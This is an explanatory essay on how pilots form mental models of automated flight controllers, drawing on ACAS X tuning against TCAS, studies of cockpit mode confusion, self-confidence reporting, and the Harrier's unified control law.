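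A pilot who takes over from a controller has no equivalent of the "compute" button in the assembly-line game. The controller may fly better than the pilot even in conditions where it is less reliable than usual, so the pilot would have to compare the two. But knowing where the controller is less reliable gives people options that the game didn't offer. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a battle game in which the researchers planted failures in the player's AI ally. One version stopped attacking whenever there was an enemy in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this could lure the enemy out of that corner and keep using the AI. Similarly, a pilot who knew that a landing controller struggled with a heavy aircraft in a strong crosswind could burn off fuel or choose another runway.

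Engineers could help by preferring controllers whose failures are easy to describe, even if they perform somewhat worse. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* suggests that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may do better as part of a team. Bansal and colleagues make a similar recommendation, and add that updates should avoid new errors in cases where users have learned to trust the system. They had found earlier that an update could make an AI more accurate and still hurt the team's performance, because users' mental models no longer fit it. A retrained landing controller might fail less often overall and still be more dangerous for a while, if it sometimes failed in conditions that pilots had come to regard as safe.

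### Controllers that report their own competence

An operator could get an estimate from the machine of how reliable the controller will be on the task at hand, instead of learning in advance where it can be relied on. Israelsen and colleagues' method for this, factorized machine self-confidence, covers five questions: how well the task is likely to turn out, how good the planning algorithm is, whether the controller's model of the world is valid, whether its objective matches what the user wants, and how well the controller has performed in the past.

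They use simulation to answer the question about outcomes. Someone first sets a standard, such as touching down within 1,000 feet of a chosen point. The software then simulates the task many times with the controller's policy and compares the results with the standard. If 97 of 100 simulated landings meet it, the pilot might see "very confident"; if 55 do, the pilot might see "uncertain" and land manually. (The numbers and labels are invented.) The pilot doesn't have to remember a list of conditions or know why the controller would perform poorly.

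In one of the group's experiments, 255 people supervised a simulated autonomous vehicle. Those who saw reports on both the likely outcome and the quality of the planning algorithm did best. This suggests people can use such reports to decide when to rely on a machine, though a supervisor at a computer has more time to read one than a pilot on final approach. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023) cites further experiments by Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed on how a robot's reports affect people's trust and performance.

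The accuracy of a report based on simulation depends on the simulator. If the simulator models gusts badly, the controller may be badly trained for them, and the report may still indicate high confidence because it comes from the same faulty model. The question about the model's validity is meant to catch this. However, Israelsen and colleagues have worked out detailed calculations only for the first two questions, and they say the other three pose fundamental difficulties.

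### Acting on a limit in flight

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested giving people short descriptions of how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. Its 225 participants detected fake reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds with an AI's help. The descriptions could make participants more accurate, partly because they caught more of the AI's mistakes and partly because they relied on it more where it performed well. Participants had the relevant facts in front of them, and no one was hurt if they chose wrongly.

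Drivers are a less encouraging example. In 2022 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, surveyed about 600 regular users of partial driving automation, which requires the driver to watch the road at all times. It found that 53% of those with General Motors' Super Cruise and 42% of those with Tesla's Autopilot were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving. In an earlier study, the institute showed 80 volunteers videos filmed from the driver's seat of a car whose lane-centering system sometimes became inactive. Most of those without training did not understand when this happened. Volunteers who had learned what the display icons meant did better but often couldn't explain why the system had become inactive.

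Both studies were done before Tesla replaced much of its hand-written driving code with an end-to-end network, which turns camera images directly into driving commands. The limits of such a network may be harder to state, and each update can change them. Drivers also get much less training than pilots, who must study their aircraft's limitations and pass regular checks. But training doesn't guarantee that a pilot will apply a limit at the right moment, as the inert knowledge of some pilots Sarter and Woods studied suggests.

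Pilots also have to recognize when they have reached a limit. They can read some conditions from an instrument, such as crosswind, but may not be able to see others, such as a thin layer of ice. Bansal and colleagues point out that two cases can look identical to a person but differ in information that only the AI has. The AI's failures then seem random. Designers can reduce this problem by stating limits in quantities that the cockpit displays, even if that rules out some conditions in which the controller would have worked.

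A detector may also leave the pilot too little time. An aircraft 200 feet above the runway and descending at 700 feet per minute will touch down in about 17 seconds. If the alarm sounds then, the pilot has to take over in conditions unusual enough to set it off. It would be much better to find the problem earlier, which is often possible in the landing example because the crew can estimate the weight, runway elevation and temperature before starting the descent. With those three fixed, only crosswind and approach speed remain, and the 100,000 cells shrink to a chart of 100. The chart could show which cells the engineers had tested. Pilots already use similar charts to work out how much runway they need.

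Such a chart can't help if a sensor fails or the controller makes a mistake in a cell where it normally works. The pilot then has to notice the problem, which requires at least a rough idea of what the aircraft should be doing. On a landing approach, the runway centerline and glide path show where the aircraft should be, and the pilot can usually see an error in time to abandon the landing. Collision avoidance allows much less time, and a pilot advised to climb when another aircraft is seconds away can't wait to see whether climbing was the right choice.

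## The case for fitting the controller to what pilots expect

Learning from experience, understanding goals, memorizing rules and knowing limits all require pilots to learn something new about a controller. Engineers can instead find out what pilots already expect and change the controller until it behaves that way, so that pilots' existing mental models stay roughly right.

Fitting the controller to pilots' expectations is most attractive where pilots have no time to think, as in collision avoidance. The function-learning research suggests that even a well-trained pilot may return to old expectations in an emergency. A controller that fits those expectations won't surprise the pilot. Engineers also need to fit a controller only once, whereas airlines have to train and retrain every pilot. New systems also rarely replace old ones all at once. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*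 (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that large airliners now carry, will remain in use well after its successor, ACAS X, is introduced. Some pilots may therefore have to switch between the two.

The invented climb shows what fitting could involve. With 500 feet to go, a pilot used to the mode-based controller expects a climb of 1,500 feet per minute, but the learned controller commands 832. Suppose that 832 is the best rate for a smooth ride, and that the engineers add a penalty for departing from what the pilot expects. The controller then picks the rate u that minimizes

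(u − 832)² + w(u − 1500)²

where w sets how much the pilot's expectation counts. The answer is u = (832 + 1500w)/(1 + w). With w = 1, the controller commands 1,166 feet per minute, which halves the surprise. With w = 3, it commands 1,333. The passengers pay for this with a more abrupt level-off.

The developers of ACAS X did something similar on a much larger scale by adjusting the costs that a computer uses to derive the system's advisories.

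### How TCAS II and ACAS X choose an advisory

Both systems track nearby aircraft. When a collision looks possible, they give the pilot a resolution advisory, which is an instruction such as "climb" or "level off". A traffic alert usually comes first to help the pilot spot the other aircraft.

Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS II, the current version of TCAS, by hand. In Katz and colleagues' simplified account, the system first projects the paths of both aircraft at their present velocities. If they would pass too close and too soon, it calculates how much vertical distance a standard climb and a standard descent would each leave, allowing the pilot five seconds to respond. It picks the direction that leaves more distance, and then the mildest advisory in that direction that leaves enough. In one example, the required distance is 400 feet and the better direction is down. Stopping the present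 climb would leave too little distance, but descending at 1,500 feet per minute would leave enough, so the system issues that advisory instead of the stronger one, 2,500 feet per minute.

A pilot could follow that reasoning, but the full logic has many more rules, including some for when to strengthen or reverse an advisory. *ACAS X* (Rosenkrans, 2014) reports a talk by Michael Castle, an engineer working on the new system for the FAA, who said that only "a small set of people" really understand the TCAS code. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that the latest revision took nearly six years, though it changed little. Pilots' expectations of TCAS must therefore come mostly from training and from the advisories themselves.

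For ACAS X, engineers specify how bad each outcome is, and a computer calculates the best advisory for every situation. The calculation treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, which has the states, actions and rewards of reinforcement learning plus explicit probabilities for which state will follow each action. In ACAS Xa, the version meant to replace TCAS, the state consists of the height difference between the aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft are close horizontally. The probabilities allow for a pilot who responds late and for another aircraft that changes its vertical speed at random.

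The computer solves the problem by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the moment when the aircraft pass. At that moment they are either dangerously close or not, so there is nothing left to predict. One step earlier, the computer takes each possible advisory, averages the costs of the situations it could lead to, and stores the result. The lowest of these averages becomes the cost of being in that state, which the computer uses for the step before. Repeating this produces a table with a cost for every combination of state and advisory. In flight, ACAS X looks up the costs in the table once a second, averages them over the positions where the other aircraft might be, and issues the advisory with the lowest cost.

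ACAS X is a learned controller because its policy comes from numerical optimization, though the policy is stored in a table and not a trained neural network. The table is no easier to memorize than a neural network. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) puts the number of regions between its grid points at 29,212,664.

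### What an alert costs

In his 2014 talk, Castle gave a near-collision a value of −1 and an alert a value of −0.01. (A near-collision again means passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.) Let p₀ be the probability of a near-collision if the system stays silent, and p₁ the probability if it alerts the pilot. Silence then has an expected value of −p₀ and an alert has one of −p₁ − 0.01, so the alert is better when

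p₀ − p₁ > 0.01

The system alerts the pilot only if doing so would cut the probability of a near-collision by more than one percentage point. If an alert would cut the probability from 3% to 0.5%, the expected penalty is 0.030 without the alert and 0.015 with it, so the system issues the alert. If the probability is only 0.8% without an alert, the system stays silent, because even an alert that was certain to prevent the near-collision would add more to the expected penalty than it removed.

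That may be less reckless than it sounds, since Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten near-collisions would be an actual collision. Castle remarked that a system that alerted pilots all the time would, in theory, be perfectly safe, but pilots who hear many unnecessary alerts may stop trusting the system. According to Rosenkrans, more than 80% of TCAS II's alerts come when the aircraft are safely and intentionally apart.

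In his example of the table in use, not alerting the pilot had a cost of 0.8 and telling the pilot to level off had a cost of 0.1, so ACAS X chose "level off". It repeats the comparison every second with fresh numbers.

The one-point rule holds when the system has a single chance to alert, but usually it can also wait. Suppose again that an alert now has an expected cost of 0.015. If the system waits a few seconds, there is an even chance that the other aircraft will turn away. Otherwise, the probability of a near-collision rises to 6%, and an alert then would cut it to 1%. Waiting therefore has an expected cost of 0.5 × (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.010, which is less than 0.015, so the system stays silent. (Apart from the 0.01 for an alert, these numbers are invented.) A pilot who knew only the one-point rule would wrongly expect an immediate alert.

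The engineers can penalize any kind of advisory that pilots dislike. Because the state includes the previous advisory, they can also penalize changes to it. If the penalty for a reversal, such as a switch from "climb" to "descend", were 0.05, the reversal would have to cut the probability of a near-collision by more than five percentage points to be chosen.

### Fifteen months of tuning

Holland and colleagues describe how a team adjusted these costs over fifteen months and nine versions of the table. The team required ACAS X to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure. The measures covered safety, disruption to normal traffic, and what the researchers called pilot acceptability. The pilot acceptability measures counted the advisories most likely to confuse pilots or make them distrust the system, above all reversals and altitude crossings. An altitude crossing requires the pilot to climb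 or descend through the other aircraft's height, and pilots are generally reluctant to climb toward an aircraft above them.

After each round, the team ran the new table and TCAS through the same simulated encounters. They measured safety on millions of encounters generated by a statistical model of US air traffic, and used more than 100,000 real encounters recorded around busy airports to see how often each system would have bothered pilots in normal flying. They then listed the undesirable behavior, worked out which costs governed it, changed those costs and recalculated the table.

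The first version was already much safer than TCAS, but pilots would have found it bewildering. It produced nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds without resolving the conflict. The standard assumption is that a pilot takes five seconds to respond to a first advisory, so the instruction would have changed more than once before the aircraft began to move. The first version also issued 54% more altitude crossings than TCAS and often reversed them afterwards.

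The computer had found a good policy for the penalties it was given, but the penalty for reversing an advisory was too low. The team raised it and made the penalty for any reversal after the first infinite, so that ACAS X could reverse only once in an encounter. They also examined many reversals by hand, and accepted one only if the other aircraft had maneuvered after the first advisory and made it unsafe. Otherwise, they reasoned, ACAS X should have issued a better advisory in the first place. A pilot would probably apply much the same standard, since a reversal makes more sense after the other aircraft has visibly changed course.

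The team adjusted the costs until ACAS X chose crossings only when the aircraft were closing fast vertically, for instance when they would cross before the pilot could respond to any other advisory. The first three versions alerted pilots less often than TCAS but told them to climb or descend more often, a problem that took longer to fix. The team raised the general cost of an alert and added a new cost that grew with the difference between the advisory and the aircraft's current vertical speed. ACAS X then replaced many instructions to climb or descend with "level off" or a limit on vertical speed.

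| Compared with TCAS | First version | Ninth version |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals | nearly five times as many | 65% or 68% fewer |
| Altitude crossings | 54% more | 53% fewer |
| Alerts of all kinds | fewer | 50% or 59% fewer |
| Disruptive climbs and descents | more | 28% fewer |
| Risk of near-collision | substantially lower | 59% lower |

Two rows have a pair of figures because the paper reports two different reductions for each, all of them large. Alerts fell by 50% and reversals by 68% according to its discussion of the results, but by 59% and 65% according to its summary table.

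Strengthened advisories, which tell the pilot to climb or descend faster than the previous advisory did, rose by 6% because ACAS X starts with the least disruptive advisory that it calculates to be safe and strengthens it if the aircraft keep getting closer. TCAS often starts with a strong advisory and then relaxes it. In the recorded encounters, TCAS relaxed a climb or descent to "level off" more than 9,200 times, compared with 14 times for ACAS X. A pilot moving from TCAS to that version of ACAS X would have had to get used to advisories that seldom became milder when they changed.

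One recorded encounter shows what the tuning achieved. The pilot's aircraft was descending while another climbed toward it and then leveled off. In simulation, TCAS issued a command to descend through the other aircraft's height, reversed it to "climb", and finally issued "level off". ACAS X waited slightly longer and issued only "level off", which the pilot had already intended to do.

### Seeing the policy in a logic plot

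The team also drew logic plots, which show a slice of the policy. The horizontal axis is the time until the aircraft pass, the vertical axis is altitude, and labeled regions show which advisory the pilot would get at each point. The plots helped the team work out why ACAS X was doing worse than TCAS in some situations.

One pair of plots compares TCAS and ACAS X when two aircraft are flying level and approaching head-on. About 26 seconds before they pass, TCAS instructs the pilot to climb or descend if the aircraft are less than 350 feet apart vertically, and to limit vertical speed if they are 350 to 600 feet apart. ACAS X alerts in much smaller regions of the plot, and mostly later. At a vertical separation of 500 feet, TCAS always alerts the pilot and ACAS X never does. That separation is normal in the United States between an aircraft flying on instruments and one whose pilot is navigating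 by sight, and such encounters produced 51% of the TCAS alerts recorded around US airports.

A pilot with years of TCAS experience would predict an alert when aircraft pass 500 feet apart, but probably considers it unnecessary because they are meant to pass at that distance. The designers of ACAS X removed the alert to give pilots what they want, even though this made the system depart from what pilots predict. Holland and colleagues say that their acceptability measures concern "pilot desires and expectations", but the two can conflict. Desires may deserve priority, because if a controller reliably does what a sensible pilot would want, pilots can anticipate it by asking what they would want themselves. Their old prediction of an alert should fade after a few encounters without one.

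Optimized policies can also give no alert when pilots would want one. Katz and colleagues plot a simplified policy that can only advise "climb" or "descend", or give no alert. When both aircraft are level and at almost the same height, it gives no alert at first, because waiting will show whether the other aircraft ends up above or below. It also gives no alert in the last moments before some collisions, when neither a climb nor a descent could prevent them. Both choices are rational given the penalties used in the optimization, but a pilot who sees an aircraft straight ahead might well conclude that the system has failed.

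A logic plot could help a pilot see such gaps, but each plot varies only height and time. An aircraft that is already climbing needs a different plot, as does one that has already received an advisory. A pilot would probably remember one or two of the dozens of plots that engineers can study.

### Familiar advisories on familiar displays

The designers kept the advisories and displays of TCAS. Pilots see and hear the same instructions in the same places and apply the same general training, according to Rosenkrans. Cleaveland and colleagues list 16 advisories, ranging from a limit on the rate of climb to an order to climb at 2,500 feet per minute or more, plus "clear of conflict", which means no action is necessary.

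Keeping this vocabulary of advisories gives pilots part of what modes give them. Each advisory is a named state that the pilot can see, with a fixed meaning. A pilot who hears "climb" knows what vertical speed to aim for without knowing anything about the table. But the pilot cannot tell from the label when an advisory will appear or what will follow it. Pilots learned this from training and experience with TCAS, and optimization has changed it. Because the display is familiar and does not indicate the new timing, pilots may overlook the change.

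### The 2022 European validation

The tuning study used mostly American traffic. EUROCONTROL, the European air navigation organization, later compared a revised ACAS Xa with TCAS II on European encounters, using 12 million flight hours of radar data and a statistical model based on that data. Its *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) describes computer simulations without human pilots. The simulated pilot waits five seconds after a first advisory, then accelerates at 0.25 g to a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute.

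In the radar encounters, resolution advisories fell by about 60%, from 1,624 to 638. When one aircraft leveled off 1,000 feet from another in level flight, advisories fell by 86%. Such level-offs are the main source of unwanted advisories in Europe. ACAS Xa was also safer overall, by 16% to 24% when pilots followed their advisories and by about 47% when one of two pilots did not. Strengthened advisories, which had risen slightly in the 2013 study, fell by well over half.

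The revised system fitted pilots' expectations less well in other respects. When the other aircraft had no collision-avoidance system, reversals more than doubled in the radar data and rose by about a third in the model. When both aircraft had one, reversals fell steeply in the model. EUROCONTROL considers a higher rate of reversals acceptable if safety also improves.

The silent encounters are a clearer mismatch. The European criteria for ACAS Xa include a test for very close encounters, such as those in which aircraft pass within half a nautical mile and 400 feet of each other near an airport. Pilots would want an advisory that requires a change of vertical speed in these encounters, so the criteria say they should get one in at least 95% of them. The radar data contained 86 such encounters. TCAS gave no advisory of this kind in two of them, and ACAS Xa gave none in 13, a success rate of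 85% for ACAS Xa. All the silent cases involved aircraft that were converging very slowly, and simulations suggested that the silence did not make collisions noticeably more likely. Working groups from the US and European standards bodies accepted it as part of a trade-off for fewer alerts and less risk overall.

EUROCONTROL therefore recommends that training material tell pilots that some very close encounters will not produce an advisory, and that a traffic alert will not always come in good time before an advisory. In encounters with aircraft that had no collision avoidance system, ACAS Xa failed to give at least five seconds' warning 104 times, compared with 71 for TCAS. So even a controller designed to feel familiar needed some new training. The two warnings are far less to learn than a new set of rules, but they cover the cases that would alarm pilots most.

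Another rule pilots had learned became slightly less reliable with ACAS Xa. International guidance advises pilots who know of nearby traffic to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute or less for the last 1,000 feet before leveling off, which helps avoid unnecessary advisories. In radar data covering 12 million flight hours, ACAS Xa issued six advisories to aircraft climbing or descending more slowly than that, and TCAS issued one. Six is so few that most pilots would never notice.

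### Networks in place of tables

Since the full tables are very large, researchers have trained prototype neural networks to reproduce them in less memory. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) did this for two simplified, open-source systems that other researchers had modeled on early versions of ACAS X. Their networks gave the right answer for at least 97% of the entries, and a small additional table corrected the rest, so the combination matched the original at every grid point. For one system, it was almost a thousand times smaller than the original.

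Christensen and colleagues justify the work by saying that ACAS X can't run on current avionics. That seems to conflict with the nine months of flights across the United States that Katz and colleagues report for ACAS Xa, although the raw tables would still need compressing. If the network and its corrections reproduce the table exactly, pilots have no new behavior to anticipate. Without the corrections, up to 3% of entries would be wrong, and tuning the original costs wouldn't show which ones.

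Other researchers have proposed training an avoidance policy directly by deep reinforcement learning, in which a large neural network learns from simulated encounters. This removes the need to divide the possible situations into a grid. But according to Katz and colleagues, such methods are often brittle and need careful tuning to produce a safe policy.

Tuning such a policy to suit pilots would probably be harder too. Dynamic programming finds the best policy for a given set of penalties, apart from grid errors. When ACAS X reversed ten times in one encounter, the team could look for the cause in the penalties or in the model of how aircraft move. With a trained network, they would also have to consider whether training had failed to find a good policy. Raising the penalty for reversals and retraining might fix that encounter but change the network's behavior in others where it had been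 satisfactory. An infinite penalty in the table rules out a second reversal everywhere, but a trained network may still produce one unless engineers add a separate rule to block it.

With either method, someone has to decide how many unnecessary alerts are worth one avoided reversal. Katz and colleagues mention preference elicitation, a family of techniques for inferring what balance people want with little mental effort on their part. The people consulted could include pilots' associations, regulators and manufacturers. This would give pilots a more direct say in that balance, but they would be stating what they want rather than what they would predict.

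### Counting reversals instead of asking pilots

The main weakness of the evidence is that the researchers largely measured acceptability by proxy. They counted reversals, crossings and complicated sequences in simulations where a formula replaced the pilot. No pilot had to predict what ACAS X would do next, and simulations with human pilots were still future work in 2013. Fewer reversals should mean fewer surprises, but the count can't show whether pilots would foresee the reversals that remain. With less practice, pilots might even find those harder to handle.

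Defenders can reply that the proxies came from pilots. During TCAS's development, pilots identified reversals and altitude crossings as advisories that needed special care, and Holland and colleagues chose their measures accordingly. The team also inspected hundreds of individual encounters and used a flight-deck simulator to check the timing and length of alerts. Later flight tests included 279 scripted encounters and collected comments from pilots, and the nine-month evaluation led to changes in the traffic alerts.

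This is a good reply for old kinds of surprise. The designers knew from experience with TCAS what to count, and they reduced most of the counts. The reply is less convincing for surprises that TCAS produced too rarely, if at all, to draw complaints. The European criteria did include a test for missing alerts in very close encounters, and it exposed a mismatch with pilots' expectations, but the working groups accepted the mismatch in exchange for fewer alerts. When designers fit a controller to pilots' expectations, they weigh those expectations against other goals, and safety or traffic flow can take priority.

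The method also requires events that can be counted. ACAS X gives one of a few named advisories at a time, so a reversal is a definite event with a definite penalty. A learned autopilot that commands a continuous rate of climb never reverses in that sense. Its designers would first have to decide how far the commanded rate must differ from the expected rate to count as a surprise, which would require knowing what rate pilots expect.

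## Are continuous policies harder to anticipate than modes?

A continuous policy may be harder to anticipate than a conventional autopilot because it has no mode names to display and no short rules to learn. But it also can't surprise the pilot by being in the wrong mode. In an autopilot with modes, the same key press can have different effects in different modes, and the automation can change modes without a command from the pilot.

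The invented climb shows how both points can be true. A pilot who knows nothing about either controller can still guess that the current climb rate will continue. The table gives each controller's climb rate now and ten seconds later, assuming the aircraft follows commands immediately.

| Feet below target now | Mode-based controller (ft/min) | Learned controller (ft/min) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,500, then 1,500 | 1,272, then 1,141 |
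| 600 | 1,500, then 1,111 | 953, then 773 |
| 500 | 1,500, then 910 | 832, then 657 |

With 1,000 feet to go, the guess is exactly right for the mode-based controller and 131 feet per minute too high for the learned one. With 500 feet to go, it is 590 feet per minute too high for the mode-based controller and 175 too high for the learned one. The learned controller's rate never changes by more than about 180 feet per minute in ten seconds, so an uninformed pilot will often be wrong about it, but only slightly. A pilot who knows the capture rule and sees the label can predict the mode-based controller much more accurately than that. Which controller is easier to anticipate therefore depends on how well real pilots know the rules of their modes.

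### Surprises that pilots reported

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, asking them to describe times when the flight management system had surprised them. This system can fly a whole route and altitude profile entered beforehand, or pilots can give it one target at a time through simpler modes. Many of the 135 pilots who replied described surprises. That fits an earlier survey by Wiener, in which about 55% of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still surprised them.

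Twenty-eight of the reports concerned mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. Most often, the pilot had chosen a climb or descent rate too steep to keep the airspeed within its target range, so the system switched to another mode to protect the airspeed. The climb or descent rate could then change dramatically although nobody had touched the controls.

In another 25 reports, pilots could not picture the descent path that the computer calculates in vertical navigation mode, so they were sometimes unable to anticipate or understand what the aircraft did to follow it. Knowing the mode's name did not help, because the name does not describe the path. A learned controller could also cause this difficulty.

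One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but an air traffic controller told them to stay at 29,000. They didn't change the cruise altitude in the computer, and the aircraft flew level past the point where it should have started down. By the time they worked out why, the airspeed had fallen from 280 knots to 190. When they started the descent, the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its path.

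The counts can't show which problem is more common in flight, because about 85% of the pilots did not reply, and those who had been surprised had more reason to reply. Another 54 reports concerned data that the computer rejected because the airline was using three slightly different versions of the software, which had little to do with either problem. Still, the reports show that giving a calculation a mode name doesn't make it predictable.

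The two researchers also watched ten crews during 15 training sessions for the same aircraft. The crews learned the basic operations quickly, but in the later sessions their mistakes and questions were mostly about how the parts of the system worked together, including when a mode was available and when the system would change modes by itself.

### Predicting modes in the simulator

The simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco tested this knowledge directly. Fourteen of the 20 pilots had flown the 737-300 in airline service, for about 1,000 hours on average, and the other six were finishing their training. Sarter and Woods asked them which mode labels they expected to see during the takeoff run. Of the two most important labels, one shows that the autothrottle is driving the engines to takeoff thrust, and the other appears at 64 knots, when the pilot can move the thrust levers without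 the autothrottle pushing them back. Five pilots expected both labels, twelve expected only one, and three expected neither.

That change at 64 knots helps explain why so many of the pilots gave the wrong procedure for abandoning the takeoff at 40 knots. Pilots normally practice abandoned takeoffs at high speed, where pulling the levers back is enough.

The pilots also had trouble leaving the approach mode, which follows radio signals down to the runway. Once the mode has captured those signals, pilots can leave it in three ways. Three pilots knew all three, and seven knew none. Six thought that pressing the approach key again would work, and five thought that selecting another vertical mode would. These guesses are reasonable, since pilots leave most modes by selecting another. If an air traffic controller had told these pilots to turn at once to avoid another aircraft, they would have lost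 time trying things that don't work.

Labels help only if pilots notice them. When the experimenters made the glide path signal fail, its indication disappeared from the display, and some pilots took several minutes to notice even though they were looking straight at the display. Several also discovered gaps in their knowledge during the session, and one remarked afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

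The same study also contains good evidence in favor of modes. Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up an approach. Experience also helped with some uncommanded changes. None of the six trainees could explain what happens if a pilot selects too steep a climb rate, but nine of the 14 experienced pilots could.

Experienced pilots also used modes to make the automation easier to follow. After takeoff, when they were low and busy, 93% of them joined a new course with a simple mode set from the panel in front of them. Most of the trainees chose a more automated mode that required them to program the computer. At 29,000 feet, with more time, most of the experienced pilots were happy to program it. Each simple mode does one thing, and the pilot must then select what comes next. Unless designers add a similarly simple setting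 to a learned controller that handles the whole climb, a pilot who loses track of it can only disconnect it.

These results come from an early generation of computerized cockpits. Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, repeated the exercise with a full simulated mission on the Airbus A320, one of the most advanced airliners of its time. Mode errors and surprises still occurred. Pilots also seemed more likely to step in late, or not at all, when the system did something undesirable. The researchers thought this might be because the A320's automation acted more independently and its parts were more closely linked.

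By 1998, Woods and Sarter had stopped treating such problems as separate faults to fix one by one. Their paper *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* argued that the problems had common causes in how people and machines coordinate, and pointed to similar patterns among doctors using computerized equipment in critical care. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, a later review that drew on 26 accidents, 20 major incidents and observations of 9,165 normal flights between 2001 and 2009 also found weaknesses in pilots' awareness of modes.

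### How pilots simplify mode rules

One reason for these gaps is the number of rules. *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results* (Javaux, 1998) lists 44 rules by which four of the 737's modes can become ready, start or stop, and estimates that the whole autopilot might have more than 100 or even 200. The operations manual was incomplete in places and wrong in others, so Javaux also needed a maintenance manual, interviews with instructors and an engineer, and several simulator sessions to finish the list. Each rule is short, but pilots have many to learn and can't look them all up in one place.

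Javaux first tried to measure how hard each rule is to apply. For example, the vertical speed mode starts if the autopilot is already capturing an altitude, the pilot selects a new altitude, and the new one differs by more than 100 feet. A pilot checking these three conditions can stop at the first that is false. If each is as likely to be true as false, the average number of checks is

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.75

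This measure gave high scores to some of the rules that pilots find difficult, but it could not explain what pilots get wrong about them. Javaux found that how often pilots meet each condition explains these errors better.

To hold the present altitude, a pilot presses a key. The key works unless the autopilot is following the glide path to the runway, but pilots hardly ever want to level off then. Because the condition is almost always met, it drops out of their mental model, which becomes "press the key to hold altitude". If a pilot presses the key 500 times in a few years, and only twice on the glide path, the simplified rule is right 99.6% of the time. The other two times, the pilot keeps pressing a key that does nothing.

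A more dangerous example occurs when a crew abandons a landing and climbs away. With two autopilots in use, the aircraft levels off at the altitude the pilots have set only if that altitude was more than 1,000 feet above them when the climb began and the tailplane is suitably trimmed. Both conditions usually hold and such climbs are rare, so some pilots expect the aircraft to level off every time. If they start the climb at 700 feet with 1,500 set, it will fly through 1,500. Pilots are more likely to make this mistake because they generalize from other climbing modes, which level off without these conditions.

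The displayed labels also don't always match the active mode. The 737's level change mode never shows its own name. If the vertical navigation mode levels off at an intermediate altitude, the display changes to "ALT HOLD" even though the navigation mode is still active, so a pilot who relies on the label will misidentify the mode.

Misjudging the mode matters most when the mode determines what the pilot's input means. Javaux cites the A320 that crashed near Mont Sainte-Odile, France, in 1992 as a case where pilots had difficulty telling which vertical mode was active. The same knob set either the angle or the rate of descent, depending on the mode, so the digits 33 meant 3.3 degrees in one mode and 3,300 feet per minute in the other. At 145 knots, a 3.3-degree descent is only about 850 feet per minute. Investigators thought the crew might have meant to set the angle but set the rate instead.

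Javaux called his results preliminary. He estimated how often each condition arises by asking instructors at Sabena, then the Belgian national airline, rather than by recording flights. The instructors confirmed some errors that his account had predicted, but he had not yet tested the account in experiments. He later developed the idea into a general method for predicting errors, described in *A method for predicting errors when interacting with finite state systems* (Javaux, 2002). The method is based on implicit learning, in which people learn without trying to find a rule.

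If Javaux is right, pilots would probably simplify a continuous policy in the same way. They would stop accounting for an input that hardly ever varies in service, however much it can affect the network's output. They might also invent modes, as people do when they partition their knowledge by context. These simplifications would be harder to correct than those of a mode rule, because an instructor can point to a forgotten condition in a written rule but would have to search for one in a network. But the error might be smaller. A pilot who forgets a condition in a mode rule may find that the aircraft doesn't level off at all, while one who overlooks an input to a smooth policy may only find that it levels off somewhat earlier than expected.

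### Removing a mode change from the Harrier's controls

Engineers have sometimes made an aircraft easier to fly by removing modes. Pilots of the Harrier, a fighter that can hover, had to change their habits in the middle of a flight. In forward flight, they climbed by pulling back on the stick. In the hover, the wings gave no lift, so they climbed by opening the throttle, and pulling back on the stick tipped the nose up and made the aircraft drift backward. A separate lever turned the engine nozzles to switch between the two kinds of flight. These had the feature that causes mode errors, because the same hand movement had different effects in each, even though nobody had programmed them as autopilot modes.

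British researchers used a modified two-seat Harrier, known as the VAAC, to develop an alternative called the unified control law. At any speed, the pilot pulls the stick back to climb and pushes it forward to descend, while a lever in the other hand controls speed. A computer divides the lift between the wings and the engine, gradually shifting it to the engine as the aircraft slows. The F-35B, the version of the F-35 that lands vertically, uses the same principle in the hover and the transition to it. Its pilots still press a button to convert the aircraft for vertical landing, but they don't have to reverse the roles of their hands.

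The unified law is good evidence that pilots can cope with complicated machinery without modes. The pilot doesn't need to know how much of the lift comes from the engine at 60 knots, because the controls work the same way regardless. The law is weaker evidence about learned controllers, because engineers wrote it by hand and designed it around a response that a pilot can describe in one sentence. The pilot also commands every change of height, whereas someone supervising an autopilot has to anticipate changes that the autopilot makes on its own.

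Designers could still apply the principle. If a learned controller accepts a target altitude or a preferred speed from the pilot, they can require that each input always has the same meaning, even if the network varies how it achieves the requested value.

### Controls that change during flight

Controllers that adapt in flight raise a separate difficulty. On NASA's modified F-15B, the pilot's own corrections occasionally set off roll oscillations while its neural networks were adjusting. NASA later tested simpler adaptive controllers on a modified F/A-18, with test pilots flying demanding tasks under simulated failures.

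A pilot and an adaptive controller can overcorrect when both respond to the same problem. Suppose that pulling the stick back one inch normally raises the nose at 8 degrees per second. Damage to the tail halves this to 4, so the pilot learns to pull two inches. Meanwhile, the controller detects the weak response and doubles the movement of the control surfaces. The two-inch pull now raises the nose at 16 degrees per second, twice what the pilot wants. The pilot eases off, and the controller may adjust again, so that each is correcting for the other's last change.

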